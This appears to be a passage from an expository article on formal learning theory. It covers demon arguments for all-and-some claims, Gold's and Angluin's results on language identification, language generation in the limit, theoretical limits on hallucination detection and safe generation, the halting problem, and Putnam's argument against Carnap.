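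If the claim is false, let s9 be the first situation with no safe action. She eventually finds a safe action in each of s1 to s8, then watches s9 forever and always answers "false". If the claim is true, she eventually finds a safe action in every situation she watches, so she moves to a new situation infinitely often. She therefore answers "true" infinitely often and never settles on "false".

The method relies on safe trials being conclusive, but harmful trials need not be. It therefore also works for solvents, as long as every substance that has a solvent eventually has a successful trial.

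Popper suggested that how well an all-and-some statement is confirmed depends on how many of its existential consequences observers have verified. Counting successes would mislead this inquirer if s1 has no safe action and every other situation has one, because her successes would increase forever although the claim is false. The method works because it tracks the first situation for which she has not yet found a safe action. Whenever she answers "false", she is conjecturing that this situation has no safe action, which one safe trial would refute. "Gold is insoluble" is a conjecture of the same kind.

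### Why no method verifies the claim in the limit

As with "there are infinitely many 1s", a demon can defeat any method for verifying the claim in the limit. He picks a situation the inquirer has not reached, makes every action in it harmful, and makes all other trials safe. Eventually the method must give an answer other than "true", or it will settle on a false verdict. The demon then makes all remaining actions in that situation safe, picks another situation the inquirer has not reached, and starts again.

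In the end every situation has a safe action, including those the demon picked, because he left each one after finitely many trials. The claim is therefore true, but the method has given some other answer infinitely often.

It follows that any method that refutes the claim in the limit must answer "false" infinitely often on some streams where every situation does have a safe action. If it eventually stopped answering "false" on every stream where the claim is true, the inquirer could replace its other answers with "true" and decide the claim in the limit, which the demon has just ruled out.

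### Limiting the actions or the situations

Mongin (1986), in *Are “All-and-Some” Statements Falsifiable After All?*, points out that Watkins's conclusion depends on an infinite domain. The safe-action example has two domains, situations and actions, and they have different effects. It also matters whether harm shows at once or may come long after the action. The table gives the class of "every situation has a safe action" in each case, and "safe" in the last column means that no harm ever follows.

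| Actions | Situations | One trial shows safety | Harm may come later |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | Π2, refutable in the limit | Π3, gradually verifiable |
| fifty, all known | unlimited | closed, refutable | closed, refutable |
| unlimited | ten | open, verifiable | Σ2, verifiable in the limit |
| fifty, all known | ten | clopen, decidable | closed, refutable |

Suppose one trial shows whether an action is safe in a given situation. The claim that every situation has a safe action still cannot be refuted, because there are unlimited actions to try, or verified, because there are unlimited situations to check. If there were only fifty actions, a situation in which all fifty proved harmful would refute the claim. If there were only ten situations, the inquirer would verify it by finding a safe action in each. With both limits, she would need at most 500 trials to decide it.

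An inquirer who knows that the number of actions is limited cannot refute the claim unless she also knows the limit. Suppose she knows that the same finite list of actions is available everywhere, but not its length, and she leaves a blank whenever her schedule calls for an action that does not exist. However many actions have failed in a situation, there may be one more. She can still decide the claim in the limit by treating the actions she has found so far as the complete list. She answers "false" if there is a situation in which every action on the list has proved harmful, and "true" otherwise. Once she has found the last action, her list is complete. From then on, she always answers "true" if the claim is true. If it is false, she settles on "false" once she has tried every action in a situation where all of them are harmful.

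Delayed harm makes the claim harder to settle because no trial can show that an action is safe. "Action a2 never leads to harm in s3" is closed, so "some action never leads to harm in s3" is a countable union of closed sets, which is Σ2. Requiring this for every situation gives a countable intersection of Σ2 sets, which is Π3.

The demon can now also defeat any method for refuting the claim in the limit. He gives every situation except s1 a harmless action, and in s1 he lets a1 cause no harm until the method outputs something other than "false". The method must eventually do so, because otherwise a1 would stay harmless and the method would settle on "false" although the claim was true. The demon then lets a1 cause harm, does the same with a2, and so on. Every action in s1 eventually causes harm, so the claim is false, yet the method never settles on "false". No method verifies the claim in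 the limit either, since all harm might be immediate, in which case the earlier demon argument applies.

With fifty known actions, delay matters much less. "At least one of these fifty never leads to harm in s3" is a union of fifty closed sets, and a finite union of closed sets is closed. The inquirer refutes the all-and-some claim when, in some situation, all fifty actions have led to harm. If the claim is false, this will eventually happen, though she may have to wait a long time for the fiftieth.

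### One action for every situation

"One action is safe in every situation" reverses the order of "all" and "some" and belongs to a different class. For a given action, "safe in every situation" is closed, because one harmful trial refutes it. The claim that some action is safe in every situation is therefore a countable union of closed sets, which is Σ2. The inquirer verifies it in the limit by the general method for Σ2 hypotheses. Its candidate is always the first action that has not yet proved harmful in any situation. No method refutes the claim in the limit, because the demon can keep one action at a time free of harm, as he did in s1.

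The new claim, that one action is safe in every situation, implies the old one, that every situation has a safe action. The converse fails if, say, a1 is safe only in s1, a2 only in s2, and so on. If harm may come late, the new claim stays at Σ2 because "in every situation" and "at every later time" both correspond to countable intersections, and two in a row combine into one. The old claim rises to Π3 because "some action" stands between them. When harm may come late, an inquirer can therefore verify in the limit that a single action is safe everywhere, but not that every situation has a safe action.

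### What a bound adds

Popper and Watkins both held that an all-and-some claim becomes scientific once someone makes it specific enough. Watkins contrasted "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" with "everybody has a mother", meaning someone to whom they were once joined by an umbilical cord. The soul-mate claim doesn't specify where to look, whereas an investigator could trace a person's life back to its beginning and find that there was no such mother. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1983) argues that atomism was irrefutable as long as its defenders could explain every failure to detect atoms by saying that atoms were too small. It became testable when a theory committed them to an estimate of the size of molecules.

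An all-and-some claim becomes refutable when its "some" is bounded. "Every substance has a solvent among these fifty" is closed, and a substance that none of the fifty dissolves refutes it. A deadline has the same effect. Nobody can refute "every letter to the ministry receives a reply", but one letter left unanswered for a week refutes "every letter receives a reply within a week".

However, the claim with the bound is stronger than the original, so a substance that resists all fifty solvents does not refute "every substance has a solvent." Watkins's own example of a man searching for a cure shows this. If he gives up after years of disappointment, he has in effect refuted the hypothesis that three years of hard research would find a cure, but not the hypothesis that a cure exists. If he never gives up, he contradicts no observation.

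A defender might respond to each refutation by raising the bound, from fifty solvents to a hundred and then to a thousand, much as an ornithologist can keep raising the number of black swans she allows as exceptions. Each of the ornithologist's claims is refutable, and if all but finitely many swans are white, at least one of them is true. No such list covers every way in which "every situation has a safe action" can be true, even if the bound may differ from one situation to another. For any list of bounded claims, suppose the first safe action in s1 comes just after those the first claim allows for s1, the first safe action in s2 comes just after those the second claim allows for s2, and so on. Then every situation has a safe action, but every claim on the list is false. A defender who works through the list will abandon each bound in turn, although the original claim is true.

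The value of a bounded test therefore depends on the reason for the bound. Popper discusses hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists searched for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, so that they knew what to look for. If they had still not found it, the failure would have counted against Bohr's theory but would not have refuted the claim that element 72 exists somewhere. Hempel had offered "every elementary particle has an antiparticle" as an all-and-some claim that scientists do use. Watkins answered that physicists had combined it with a description of an experiment at Berkeley to predict that certain events would appear about once an hour. If none had appeared for a long time, that could have counted against the description of the experiment instead of the claim about antiparticles.

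The inquirer can also leave the claim unchanged and put the bound into her background assumptions. If she assumes that only fifty solvents exist, a substance that none of them dissolves refutes "every substance has a solvent". Hempel similarly noted that some all-and-some statements become falsifiable in combination with a further universal hypothesis. If the bound is part of the claim, the person who makes the claim must explain why a solvent should be among those fifty, whereas if it is a background assumption, a critic who announces a refutation must explain why there cannot be a fifty-first, which further trials of the same fifty cannot show.

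## What can be learned from examples alone?

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold asked what a learner can achieve from examples alone, and what it can achieve when it also sees non-examples. A child learning a language mostly hears sentences that belong to it, and adults rarely list the ones that do not. A chemist looking for solvents, by contrast, sees failures as well as successes.

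### Gold's model

In Gold's model a language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. She receives one datum at a time and names a language after each, without being told whether her guess is right. She identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, she always names it. She identifies a class in the limit if she does this for every language in it, in whatever order the data arrive.

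Gold's abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces, distinguishes two ways of presenting a language. A text lists every string of the language at least once, in any order. An informant labels every string over the alphabet as inside or outside the language. If a string has not yet appeared in a text, the learner cannot tell whether it will appear later or is not in the language.

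### Gold's negative result

*Theorem.* If a class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language, no learner identifies it from text.

Take an alphabet with the single letter *a*, so that the strings are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. The class contains every finite set of these strings, and also the infinite language A, which contains them all. An adversary, who plays the part of the demon, chooses the text while he watches the learner's guesses:

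1. He shows *a* repeatedly until she guesses {*a*}. She must do so eventually, because *a*, *a*, *a*, ... is a text for {*a*}.
2. He shows *aa* repeatedly until she guesses {*a*, *aa*}. She must do so eventually, because the data so far, followed by *aa* for ever, form a text for {*a*, *aa*}.
3. He shows *aaa* repeatedly until she guesses {*a*, *aa*, *aaa*}, and so on.

One run might begin like this:

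| String shown | Her guess | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | A | 1 |
| *a* | {*a*} | 1 ends |
| *aa* | {*a*} | 2 |
| *aa* | {*a*, *aa*} | 2 ends |
| *aaa* | A | 3 |
| *aaa* | {*a*, *aa*, *aaa*} | 3 ends |

If some stage never ends, the learner fails to identify a finite language in the class. If every stage ends, the adversary has shown every string in A and so has produced a text for A, but the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely often and so has not settled on A. The same argument works for any other infinite language, with its strings in place of *a*, *aa*, *aaa*.

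Without A, the class is easy to identify, since the learner can always guess the set of strings she has seen. A alone is also easy, since she can always guess A. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that the difficulty comes from how the languages in the class are related, not from the complexity of any one of them. The argument needs only an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next (a subset that lacks at least one of its strings), and one language that consists of all their strings. The regular languages, which a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise, include all finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify the whole class from text.

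### Why labelled strings help

With an informant, a learner can identify every language in any countable list L1, L2, L3 and so on. She applies the general method for solvable questions by guessing the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong language listed before the target differs from it on some string, and she drops that language once the informant labels the string.

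If the informant labels the strings in a fixed order, each language corresponds to exactly one data stream. A set containing one stream is closed, so the question "which language is it?" has countably many closed answers and is solvable.

The same rule fails with a text. Suppose A comes before {*a*} on the list and the target is {*a*}. The learner never gets past A, because every string in a text for {*a*} is also in A. With an informant, the learner would eventually see *aa* labeled as outside the language and reject A. Moving A further down the list does not help, because infinitely many finite languages still come after it.

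### Angluin's tell-tales

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a countable class of languages is identifiable from text exactly when each language in it has a tell-tale. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set D of strings in L such that no language in the class both contains D and is a proper subset of L.

For example, let L*n* contain the strings of *a*s whose length is a multiple of *n*. The string of length 6 is a tell-tale for L6, because the only languages in the class that contain it are L1, L2, L3 and L6, and none of these is a proper subset of L6. A learner can identify this class by guessing L*n*, where *n* is the shortest length she has seen. In Gold's class, {*a*, *aa*} is its own tell-tale, but A has none, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class and a proper subset of A.

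Tell-tales are enough if the learner always guesses the first language on her list that contains everything she has seen and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. The target K eventually meets both conditions and continues to meet them. Suppose an earlier language L, different from K, did the same. Then L would contain the whole text, so K would be a proper subset of L. But K would also contain L's tell-tale, which appeared in a text for K, and this contradicts the definition of a tell-tale. Every earlier language therefore drops out or never qualifies, and the learner settles on K.

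To see that tell-tales are necessary, suppose L has none. At each stage, the adversary picks a language in the class that is a proper subset of L and contains both the strings shown so far and the next string of L. The adversary presents that language until the learner names it, then starts the next stage. If some stage never ends, the learner fails on that stage's language. If every stage ends, the adversary has presented a text for L on which the learner names smaller languages infinitely often, so the learner fails on L.

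### Tell-tales as locally closed sets

Each language in the class can be treated as a possible world, with observations of the form "the target contains this string". If D is a tell-tale for L, then L is the only language in the class that contains D and has no strings outside L. The hypothesis that the target contains D is verifiable, so it is open, and the hypothesis that the target has no strings outside L is refutable, so it is closed. The hypothesis that the target is L is the intersection of these two, so it is locally closed.

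Conversely, suppose that "the target is L" is the intersection of an open set U and a closed set C. Since L is in U, some finite set D of strings in L entails U. Take any language L′ in the class that contains D and is a subset of L. L′ is in U because it contains D. A text for L′ never rules out L, so it never rules out C, and since C is closed, L′ is in C. Since only L is in both U and C, L′ is L, and D is therefore a tell-tale for L.

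Baltag and colleagues' characterisation of solvable questions therefore covers this case, in which each answer is a single language. A topological space is called T_D if each single point forms a locally closed set. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) showed in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that, for languages, this property is equivalent to Angluin's condition.

### Identifying a language and assessing one hypothesis

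A learner who cannot identify a class may still assess many hypotheses about the target. In Gold's class, "the target is {*a*, *aa*}" is decidable in the limit, because the learner can answer "true" whenever those are exactly the strings seen so far. "The target is finite" is verifiable in the limit by the same method as "there are only finitely many 1s", with each new string counted as a 1. Its negation, "the target is A", is not verifiable in the limit, which is enough to make the class unidentifiable.

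An inquirer may be able to assess every answer to a question without being able to solve it. Baltag and colleagues consider measurements that confine a quantity to ever narrower intervals. "The quantity is exactly 2" is refutable, because if it is false some interval will exclude 2, and the same holds for every other value. But there are uncountably many values and only countably many finite sequences of measurements, so no method can identify the right value in every case. This cannot happen with a countable class of languages, because a question with countably many answers is solvable whenever each answer is verifiable in the limit.

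### What the theorem implies about children

Gold's theorem became famous among linguists and psychologists because of an argument that knowledge of language is partly innate. Explicit correction rarely teaches children which sentences are ungrammatical. If nothing restricted the languages children could consider, those languages would include a growing chain of the kind that makes learning from examples alone impossible. Since children do learn their languages, something must restrict which ones they consider, and since they need this restriction from the start, it must be innate.

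The philosophers Fiona Cowie and Jesse Prinz object that children have indirect negative evidence. A child who expects to hear a certain kind of sentence but never does can conclude that it is not in the language. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem applies to every possible learner, including those that treat a sentence's absence as evidence. If a learner excludes *aaa* after a thousand strings without it, the adversary can wait longer before showing it.

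That reply assumes that the adversary can delay any string for arbitrarily long. Suppose instead that every string of the target with at most *n* letters had to occur among the first 1,000 × *n* data. Any string of that length missing from those data would then not be in the target, so the learner could label strings as an informant would. Whether indirect negative evidence can help a child therefore depends on what her surroundings guarantee about when strings appear, which Gold's theorem does not address.

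Johnson's own objection is that Gold's standard of success differs too much from a child's. Gold requires the learner to name exactly the right language, on every possible text, with no time limit. A child has to acquire something close enough to the language around her, in normal surroundings, within a few years. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes about 4.28 million sentences. A class can meet either standard without meeting the other, so the fact that children learn their languages does not show that human languages form a class with tell-tales. Even if they did, nothing in the theorem implies that this restriction would have to be innate.

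### Generating without identifying

A language model has to produce new sentences, but it does not have to name the language they belong to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapted Gold's problem to this task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The target K is one of a countable list of infinite languages, and an adversary presents a text for it. After each string in the text, an algorithm outputs a string of its own. The algorithm can check whether any given string belongs to any given language on the list, but it does not know which one is K, and it receives no feedback on its outputs. It generates from K in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a string of K that has not yet appeared in the text.

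This can be easy even when identification is impossible. One example is the class containing the language of all even-length strings of *a*s, that language with *a* added, with *a* and *aaa* added, and so on, together with A. These languages form a growing chain, so no learner identifies the class. But an algorithm that always outputs a new even-length string is correct from the beginning.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of infinite languages. They call a language critical if it contains everything in the text so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that does so too. At step *t* the algorithm looks at the first *t* languages, finds the last critical one, and outputs its first string that the text has not shown. Here it is at work on the multiples, with L3 as the target and strings given by their lengths:

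| Step | Length shown | Languages that fit | Critical | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L1 | L1 | 1 (wrong) |
| 2 | 6 | L1, L2 | L1, L2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 3 | 3 | L1, L3 | L1, L3 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | L1, L3 | L1, L3 | 15 |

This always works because any language before K on the list that does not contain all of K drops out when a string it lacks appears. After finitely many steps, the only earlier languages left contain K, so K is critical and stays critical. Every later critical language is a subset of K. Once the algorithm's search has reached K, the last critical language is K or one of its subsets, so every output is correct. Since all the languages are infinite, there is always a new string to output. No finite number of membership checks can show that one infinite language is a subset of another, so the final version of the algorithm compares longer and longer finite portions of them.

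The algorithm may keep moving to smaller and smaller subsets of K, leaving out most of the language. Kleinberg and Wei measure this by density, roughly the share of K's strings that the algorithm eventually outputs. The original algorithm's output can have density zero. They found an algorithm that always achieves at least one half, which is the best possible because the adversary can show about half of the strings before any algorithm outputs them. They also proved that generation remains possible when the adversary shows only an infinite part of K. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit (Extended Abstract)* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) proves that generation remains possible for countable collections when the algorithm must protect the privacy of its input.

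The list does have to be countable. A later paper with the same main title, *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), by Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang, describes two uncountable classes of sets of integers. Every set in the first contains all integers from some point upwards, so an algorithm can output 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every set in the second contains all negative integers, so it can output −1, −2, −3 and so on. No algorithm succeeds on both classes together. The adversary starts as if the target were in the first class. Each time the algorithm outputs a large integer that he has not shown, he permanently leaves it out of the target and shows the next negative integer. If this happens infinitely often, the target is in the second class and the algorithm has made infinitely many errors.

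The theorem also assumes that the text contains no mistakes, and it gives no bound on how many examples the algorithm needs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Generation* that even for simple classes this number can exceed every computable bound.

### Detecting hallucinations

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats the set of true statements as a language K from a countable class, and the statements that a language model can output as a set G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. A detector receives a text for K and can check whether any given statement belongs to G or to any language in the class. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always judges correctly whether the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can succeed for the class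 exactly when the class is identifiable from text.

One direction is simple. A detector that can identify K checks the first *t* statements and reports a hallucination if any is in G but not in its current guess. The guess is eventually right, and if G contains a false statement, the detector eventually reaches it.

Conversely, suppose a detector exists. The learner runs it on each language on the list, treating the language as the output of a model. She guesses the first language that fits the text and that the detector currently reports as free of hallucinations. Only finitely many languages come before K on the list, and each is eventually eliminated, either by the text because it lacks some string of K, or by the detector because it contains all of K and other strings too. She therefore eventually settles on K.

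In Gold's class, a model that can output every string is free of hallucinations exactly when the target is A, the language of all strings. No method can verify in the limit, from examples alone, that the target is A.

Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say that no detector exists for the class of multiples. Every language in that class has a tell-tale, so by their own theorem a detector exists.

With labelled examples of both true and false statements, detection is possible for every countable class. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as a statement labelled false turns out to be in G, so "the model hallucinates" is verifiable, and the detector does not need the list of languages. The proof assumes that every statement eventually receives a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as support for training models on human feedback, but that feedback covers only a small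 sample of statements, so the theorem gives the practice limited support.

They also treat the negative result as a strong sign that detection is even harder in practice. As with children, this does not follow, because real data may be more helpful than an adversary's. The model also ignores prompts, and it counts a system as hallucinating if even one of its possible outputs is false, however rarely that output would occur.

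### Generating safely

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language H, which may overlap with K. The adversary labels each string 1 if he drew it from K and 0 if he drew it from H, and every string of each language eventually appears with that language's label. The safe language consists of the strings in K that are not in H.

In safe identification, the learner must, from some point on, always name the safe language. Harmful strings resemble the negative examples that make identification possible with an informant, but a string labelled only 1 so far may still be labelled 0 later. The proof that no learner succeeds in general lets K contain all integers and H contain the nonnegative even numbers and possibly some negative integers. The adversary withholds the label 0 from −1 until the learner guesses that no negative integer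 is harmful, then withholds it from −2 until she guesses that −1 is the only harmful one, and so on. If she always makes the guess the adversary is waiting for, every negative integer turns out to be harmful, and she has guessed wrongly infinitely often. Since K is fixed, this is Gold's problem with H as the target.

In safe generation, the algorithm must eventually output only new strings from the safe language if that language is infinite. If it is finite or empty, the algorithm must eventually output only a special symbol that means "nothing safe to generate". Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for some classes of languages, even if it can ask whether any one language contains another. In a simpler version of their construction, K contains all strings of *a*s, and the harmful language H contains all odd-length strings and perhaps some even-length ones. The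 adversary labels only odd-length strings as harmful until the algorithm outputs a new even-length string, say of length 12. The adversary then labels all even-length strings up to length 12 as harmful, and does the same each time the algorithm outputs a longer one. If the algorithm ever stops outputting longer ones, infinitely many safe strings remain and it fails to generate them. If it never stops, every string turns out to be harmful, and it fails because it should eventually have output only the special symbol.

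This example depends on the special symbol. Without it, an algorithm could always output an even-length string longer than any harmful one seen so far, and would succeed whenever infinitely many safe strings remained.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also argue that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Given a safe generator, a learner could test whether one candidate language contains another by presenting the second as K and the first as H, then checking whether the generator outputs the special symbol. The learner could then order the candidates by size and guess the smallest that fits the text. Their proof assumes that after some point the generator is right about every pair of candidates, but with infinitely many pairs there may be no such point.

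The method of Karbasi and colleagues avoids this problem for classes in which a language that properly contains another always has infinitely many extra strings. The learner gives the generator the text as harmful strings and a candidate's strings as permitted ones. The generator eventually outputs only the special symbol if the candidate is the target, and only strings if the candidate properly contains the target. The learner guesses the first candidate that fits the text and currently yields the symbol. Only the finitely many candidates up to the target have to settle.

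Safe generation is possible if every permitted language on the list has infinitely many strings outside every harmful one. The algorithm uses Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method to find a language that is eventually inside K, and it excludes all strings in the first harmful language on the list that fits the harmful strings seen so far. This harmful language eventually contains all of H. It may be larger than H, which would prevent identification, but here it only makes the algorithm exclude more strings than necessary. By assumption, the language found inside K still has infinitely many strings left.

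Safe generation is also possible if K and H have only finitely many strings in common. All of these eventually appear in the data, and after that any new string of K is safe. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that safe generation is achievable under narrow definitions of harm but can be impossible under a very broad one. Their model treats harm as a fixed property of a string, regardless of who asks for it or why. Success in the limit also allows the algorithm to produce any finite number of harmful outputs before it settles.

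## What can a computer settle in the limit?

So far, a method could be any function from finite sequences of data to verdicts, even one that no program can compute. A computer can use only computable methods, and some of the guarantees that hold for unrestricted methods fail under this restriction.

### The halting problem

An observer who watches a running program without knowing its code can verify that it halts, but not that it will never halt. The code and the input together determine whether the program halts, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out the answer for every program and input.

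Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program halts on a given input. Someone could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program as input. D uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, then loops forever if it does and halts if it does not. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, so H cannot exist.

Kelly compares this with the problem of induction. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* likens the inquirer with endless data to someone sucking in an infinite noodle, and the inquirer with a program's text to someone sucking on a sweet that fits in the mouth but never dissolves. Neither inquirer ever finishes digesting the input. In *Uncomputability*, Kelly recommends accepting convergence to the truth in the limit as the response to both problems.

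### Two hierarchies

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks properties of numbers, and also of programs, because a program's text can be coded as a number. A relation is checkable if some program always determines in finite time whether it holds. For example, "program *p* halts within *n* steps" is checkable, because one can run *p* for *n* steps. A property of *x* is Σ1 if it has the form "there is an *n* such that R(*x*, *n*)", where R is checkable, and Π1 if it has the form "for every *n*, R(*x*, *n*)". It is Σ2 if it has the form "there is an *n* such that for every *m*, R(*x*, *n*, *m*)", and Π2 if it has the form "for every *n* there is an *m* such that R(*x*, *n*, *m*)". Each further alternation between "there is" and "for every" adds a level, and a property that is both Σ*k* and Π*k* is Δ*k*.

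The Borel hierarchy ranks hypotheses about future data, regardless of how hard it is to compute a verdict. When the inquirer already has a question in full, the arithmetical hierarchy ranks it by the extent to which a program can settle it.

| Level | Property of a program whose text she has | Hypothesis about data to come | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ1 | It halts within 100 steps | The first raven is black | decidable |
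| Σ1 | It halts | Some raven is not black | verifiable |
| Π1 | It never halts | All ravens are black | refutable |
| Σ2 | It halts on only finitely many inputs | There are only finitely many 1s | verifiable in the limit |
| Π2 | It halts on every input | There are infinitely many 1s | refutable in the limit |

Kelly and Schulte place both kinds of question on one scale by letting R apply to data streams as well as numbers, while requiring that a program read only finitely many observations before it answers. A program can then verify in the limit exactly those hypotheses about data that are Σ2 on this scale.

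The two rankings can differ on the same hypothesis. Suppose the first observation is a number, and the hypothesis is that the program with that number never halts. One observation determines the answer, so the hypothesis is clopen and an unrestricted method decides it at once. No program can decide it, because that would solve the halting problem. A program can only refute it, by running the numbered program until it halts.

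### Trial and error

Putnam (1965) and Gold (1965) published consecutive papers on what programs can do if they may correct themselves. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam let a program answer "yes" or "no" repeatedly and change its answer any finite number of times. Only the last answer has to be correct, and the program does not have to indicate which answer is the last. He called a property that some program decides in this way a trial-and-error predicate. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold described algorithms that keep guessing forever and eventually settle on the correct answer, and he called the sets they decide limiting recursive.

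A computer can solve the halting problem by trial and error. It first answers "no" and simulates the given program step by step, switching permanently to "yes" if the program halts. This method revises its answer at most once, and Putnam characterised the properties for which some fixed number of revisions is enough. If the program never halts, "no" is right from the start, but as Putnam wrote of such procedures, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

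*Theorem.* The trial-and-error predicates are exactly the Δ2 properties.

For one direction, suppose a program always settles on the correct answer to whether *x* has the property. Then *x* has the property exactly when there is a stage from which every answer is "yes", which is a Σ2 condition. Since the answers always settle, *x* also has the property exactly when every stage is followed by a "yes", which is a Π2 condition.

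For the other direction, suppose the property is both Σ2 and Π2. Then *x* has it exactly when there is an *a* such that R1(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds for every *b*, and lacks it exactly when there is an *a* such that R2(*x*, *a*, *b*) holds for every *b*. The program applies the alternating method for hypotheses about data to the candidates "R1 with *a* = 0", "R2 with *a* = 0", "R1 with *a* = 1" and so on. The R1 candidates correspond to the answer "yes" and the R2 candidates to "no". At stage *n*, the program tests them against every *b* below *n* instead of waiting for new observations.

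Putnam adds that a program could decide these properties with certainty if it could consult an oracle, an imaginary source that always answers halting questions correctly. Trial and error alone gives no signal that the revisions are over, but the oracle can provide one. Given a procedure that settles, one can write a second program that searches its answers after stage *n* and halts if it finds a change. The oracle can tell whether this search halts. A program that asks the oracle about *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a stage after which the answer never changes, and that answer is correct.

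A procedure can also work with the eventual answers of another, which gives a limit of limits. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that repeating Gold's operation in this way yields every level of the arithmetical hierarchy above the first.

### Does a program halt on every input?

"Program *p* halts on every input" is an all-and-some claim, because it requires that for every input there is a number of steps after which *p* halts. A program can refute it in the limit by using the method for safe actions, replacing situations with inputs and actions with numbers of steps.

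No program can verify the claim in the limit. The demon argument doesn't apply directly, because the demon chose the results of the inquirer's trials, whereas the text of *p* already determines what *p* does. The proof instead constructs a program that plays the demon's part. Suppose a program V gives an answer about *p* at every stage, and settles on "yes" exactly when *p* halts on every input. Kleene's recursion theorem (which Belot calls a magic trick in *Mechanical Turkeys*) lets us write a program *q* that uses its own text. On input *n*, *q* runs V on the text of *q* and halts once V has given *n* answers other than "yes".

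- If V settles on "yes" about *q*, it gives only finitely many other answers. On large inputs *q* therefore waits forever, and V is wrong.
- If V does not settle on "yes", it gives other answers infinitely often. Then *q* halts on every input, and V is wrong again.

No trial-and-error procedure can settle the claim that a program always halts, because it would also verify the claim in the limit, and no procedure can do that. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program always halts.

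Every other Π2 question reduces to the question of whether a program halts on every input. The statement "for every *n* there is an *m* such that R(*x*, *n*, *m*)" is true exactly when a program that takes *n* as input and searches for a suitable *m* halts on every input. Similarly, every Σ1 question reduces to whether some search halts.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Rudolf Carnap wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a function that gives the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence. As Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap's aim to be a universal learning machine, and argued in 1963 that no such machine is possible. Putnam imposed two conditions on the rule that assigns the probabilities. If the data follow any computable pattern, the probability the rule gives to the next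 item must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The rule must also be computable, or at least satisfy a weaker requirement of that kind.

To see how the conditions conflict, take Laplace's rule, which gives probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to a 1 after *n* observations that include *k* 1s. Build a sequence against it by writing 0 whenever the rule gives a 1 more than one half, and 1 otherwise:

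| Data so far | Probability of a 1 | Next item |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever, and Laplace's rule never gives the actual next item a probability above one half. Another rule could learn the alternation, but the same construction produces a sequence that rule fails to learn. The sequence is computable whenever the rule is, so no computable rule learns every computable pattern.

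Carnap replied that the inductive methods he had published did not assume that observations come in an order. For methods that do, he would consider only "laws of finite span", under which each item depends on a fixed number of items immediately before it. He thought no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law that exactly the prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam insisted that scientists could establish such a law, so an adequate reconstruction of their methods had to be able to establish it too. Carnap's restriction does escape the proof, because a program can list all deterministic laws of finite span. A computable rule can therefore learn them all, and the sequence that defeats the rule follows no law on the list. Whether science needs laws outside the list remains in dispute.

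An unrestricted learner has no such difficulty, because there are only countably many computable sequences and she can work through a list of them. No program can list programs for all of these sequences without also listing some that fail to compute a sequence. If one could, the sequence whose *k*th item is the opposite of the *k*th item of the *k*th sequence on the list would be computable but missing from the list.

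Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they test theories that people propose. A scientist who always uses the first proposed hypothesis consistent with the data will eventually adopt any true computable hypothesis, provided someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, following Kelly and others, objects that the supply of proposals acts as an oracle. If a program generates the proposals, they leave out some computable pattern. If no program does, Carnap's defenders may ask for the same supply. A Bayesian who spreads her probability over the proposed hypotheses does just as well.

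Belot reports that programs can learn to predict some classes of patterns, but that for some of these classes no program can do so by using the first hypothesis on a list that fits the data. For any computable predictor, some computable Bayesian learner can match it, but in general that learner cannot become highly confident in its predictions, however much data it sees.

### Predictions computable only in the limit

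In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that learns every computable pattern, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. The method takes a weighted average of all computable prediction rules. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that this works because, under logarithmic loss, the average's total loss exceeds that of rule *i* by at most −log *w*(*i*), where *w*(*i*) is the rule's weight. With base-2 logarithms, the average's total loss is never more than 10 bits above that of a rule with weight 1/1024. By Putnam's argument, however, the average is not computable.

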